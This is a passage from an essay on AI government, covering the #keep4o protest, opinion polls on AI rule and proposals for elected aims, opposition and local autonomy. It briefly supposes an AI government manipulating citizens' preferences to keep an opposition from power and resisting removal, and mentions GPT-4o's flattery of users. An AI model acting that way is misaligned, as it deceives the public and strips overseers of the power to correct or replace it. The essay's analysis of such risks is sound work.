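The #keep4o users partly fit Freud's account of a group united by a shared ideal. They all loved GPT-4o, recognized the same feeling in strangers and began to act together. But Freud thought that a group falls apart when it loses its leader, and these users were hardly a group until OpenAI took the model away. They are closer to the girls in his boarding-school example, who had no leader but noticed something they had in common.

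GPT-4o also poorly fits Freud's concept of an ideal, because such an ideal judges people and GPT-4o was known for flattering them. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made the model too agreeable. Users may have been attached to it as people are to an affectionate friend, in which case Freud's theory of leaders explains little about their attachment.

The researcher Huiqian Lai analysed nearly 1,500 social media posts from the protest. Some users depended on the model for their work, and others had formed a relationship with it. Lai concluded that losing the choice between models turned their private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. On this account, the passion came partly from having no say in the decision, as in the exam case, although these users were defending an AI system instead of attacking one.

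Something similar could happen under an AI government that talked to its citizens every day. Lonely people, or people officials had always treated badly, might feel that it was the first government to listen to them. Some would defend it against politicians who wanted to limit its powers, and would come to see those politicians and their voters as a "they". Their attachment would then make the system more stable without making the country more peaceful. This attachment would also restrict the designers, because citizens might resist a better version as strongly as users resisted GPT-5.

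### What people think of AI rule

In a survey that IE University in Spain published in 2021, 51 percent of European respondents supported giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. Support was 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of British respondents were opposed. The question concerned only some of the seats, and respondents could say yes because they wanted fewer politicians, so the result is weaker evidence that Europeans wanted to be governed by machines than many newspapers took it to be.

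Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran a more careful test in 2020. They randomly assigned 572 people in Germany to judge one of three ways the European Union might set its budget, with decisions made by politicians, an AI system, or both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and its results as highly when politicians and AI decided together as when politicians decided alone, but tended to see an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate.

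More recent surveys cover far more powerful systems, and the answers vary more. Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 whether an advanced AI should control most public policy. According to Beliefnet, 41 percent supported the idea and 49 percent strongly opposed it. Support was higher among young conservatives, at 55 percent.

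In late 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. According to *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), two thirds rejected a blissful, carefree life in which AI did nearly all the work, made nearly all the decisions and looked after people like pet dogs. About six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that would prevent harm.

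These results are a problem for a system that maximizes measured welfare, because most people refused what it would aim to give them. A system that aggregated preferences would have to give up power if it followed the majority, who would prefer that it not rule.

Sampling error of two or three percentage points can't explain the difference between the two American surveys. The first covered only younger voters and was about policy, while the second covered all adults and was about a whole way of life. The wording also matters, because few people want to be compared to a dog. The pollster warrants some caution too, since ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticized an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. However, ITIF is a think tank that generally favours new technology, and it published its criticism in March, before the poll on AI rule appeared.

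Opinions like these are not yet passions in Mouffe's sense. Two thirds of the people in a sample may dislike the idea of AI rule without feeling that they belong together, like the miners who each lie awake worrying about their own mortgage. They would need marches, meetings and leaders to become a movement. The exam protests show how quickly this can happen, but those students were already connected through schools and friends, and they all received the bad news on the same day.

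### Human control of the aims

An AI government might provoke hostility because people have no say in it. One proposal is to give them some say by letting them choose the aims while the system chooses the means. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for a similar division, in which voters decide how to measure national welfare and betting markets estimate which policies would raise it.

In the earlier example, closing the coal mine lowered the miners' life satisfaction by 6,000 units and raised their neighbours' by 30,000. An elected parliament could give more weight to each unit lost by people whose industry is disappearing. With a weight of six, the miners' loss would count as 36,000 and the mine would stay open. Parties could campaign for different weights, and the losers could try to change the weight at the next election. This would restore the conflict between rival projects for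 society that Mouffe thinks a rational procedure leaves out.

Under this arrangement, the optimizer would lose 24,000 units by its original measure, and also the power to correct an aim that it calculated to be a mistake. The division of labour would also be imperfect, because once people knew that the mine closed at a weight of four and stayed open at six, they would argue about the mine and choose the weight to match.

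The exam case shows another weakness, because ministers did control the aim. They asked for results in line with earlier years, and Ofqual found a way to produce them. Few people objected to this aim until they saw that it required some students to fail. The Office for Statistics Regulation advises policy makers to ask whether a model's results are publicly acceptable even if they are "right". Control of the aims would therefore mean much more if the system had to publish the likely results of each aim before the vote, and if voters could reopen the question later. An AI would be well suited to publishing these results, since it could show every town how each party's weights would affect it.

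### An elected opposition

An elected opposition would have the right to see the system's calculations, propose other policies, and replace the system or its aims if it won. People could then vote for someone who wants to get rid of the government, which they could not do if they controlled only its aims. Both supporters and opponents of the system could lose an election and try again, which would restore the safe defeat that Canetti saw in parliament.

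Political opposition would mainly harm long-term policies. Suppose a programme takes 20 years to produce any benefit and, with elections every four years, must survive four of them first. If each election carries a 30 percent chance that the winners cancel it, the programme has a 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, chance of lasting long enough. A maximizer that expected this would choose quicker and smaller benefits, much as elected politicians do. The country would lose a lot if the maximizer's aims were right, but cancelling programmes would also be how the country discovered that the aims were wrong and changed course. Nobody can know in advance whether the aims are right.

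If a maximizer calculated that the opposition would govern badly, it would also have a reason to keep the opposition out of power, because doing so would raise expected welfare. It could try to do this by shaping what people wanted. Its designers would have to keep it away from the media, the electoral rolls and the funding of parties, and make it accept removal without resistance. The opposition would also need access to the same data and an AI system of its own to check the calculations or offer a credible alternative.

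An opposition party that promised only to run the same system slightly better would give voters little to identify with. Research on party convergence suggests that this matters, though less than Mouffe believes.

### Local autonomy

Designers could also let local communities decide some matters, as two measures that Bonatesta lists as approved in November 2026 do. In Grove City, Ohio, a developer now needs voters' approval for any project that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses over half a million gallons of water daily. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must approve development of one proposed data-center site if it costs more than $450 million. An AI government could work under similar rules, making thousands of small decisions itself and leaving the largest ones to the people they would affect.

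This would give a town the power to refuse, so its agreement would count as a concession, which matters for recognition between regions. It would also keep some disputes narrow. People in Grove City can fight about a data center without having to decide what they think of AI, the government or each other's religion.

The drawback is that towns can block projects that would benefit the country. Suppose a data center brings 100 units of benefit to people elsewhere and harms its host town by 20. If every town refuses, the country loses a net benefit of 80 units per project. The government could offer the town 25 units as compensation and still leave 75 for everybody else. Such offers may work when people are worried about electricity bills and water, but the experiments on sacred values suggest that they could make things worse when people feel their identity is at stake.

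Autonomy can also sharpen the division between groups. If the valley already has its own language and church, its own government adds another difference between the same groups, which Brewer's work suggests is dangerous. A local majority may also mistreat a local minority, so the central government would still have to protect some rights everywhere.

The hardest problem is deciding who counts as local. The mine will probably stay open if only the mining town votes on it, but will probably close if the 100,000 neighbours who breathe the dust vote too. Whoever draws the boundary nearly decides the result, so an AI government that could redraw it before each vote would have given up very little power.
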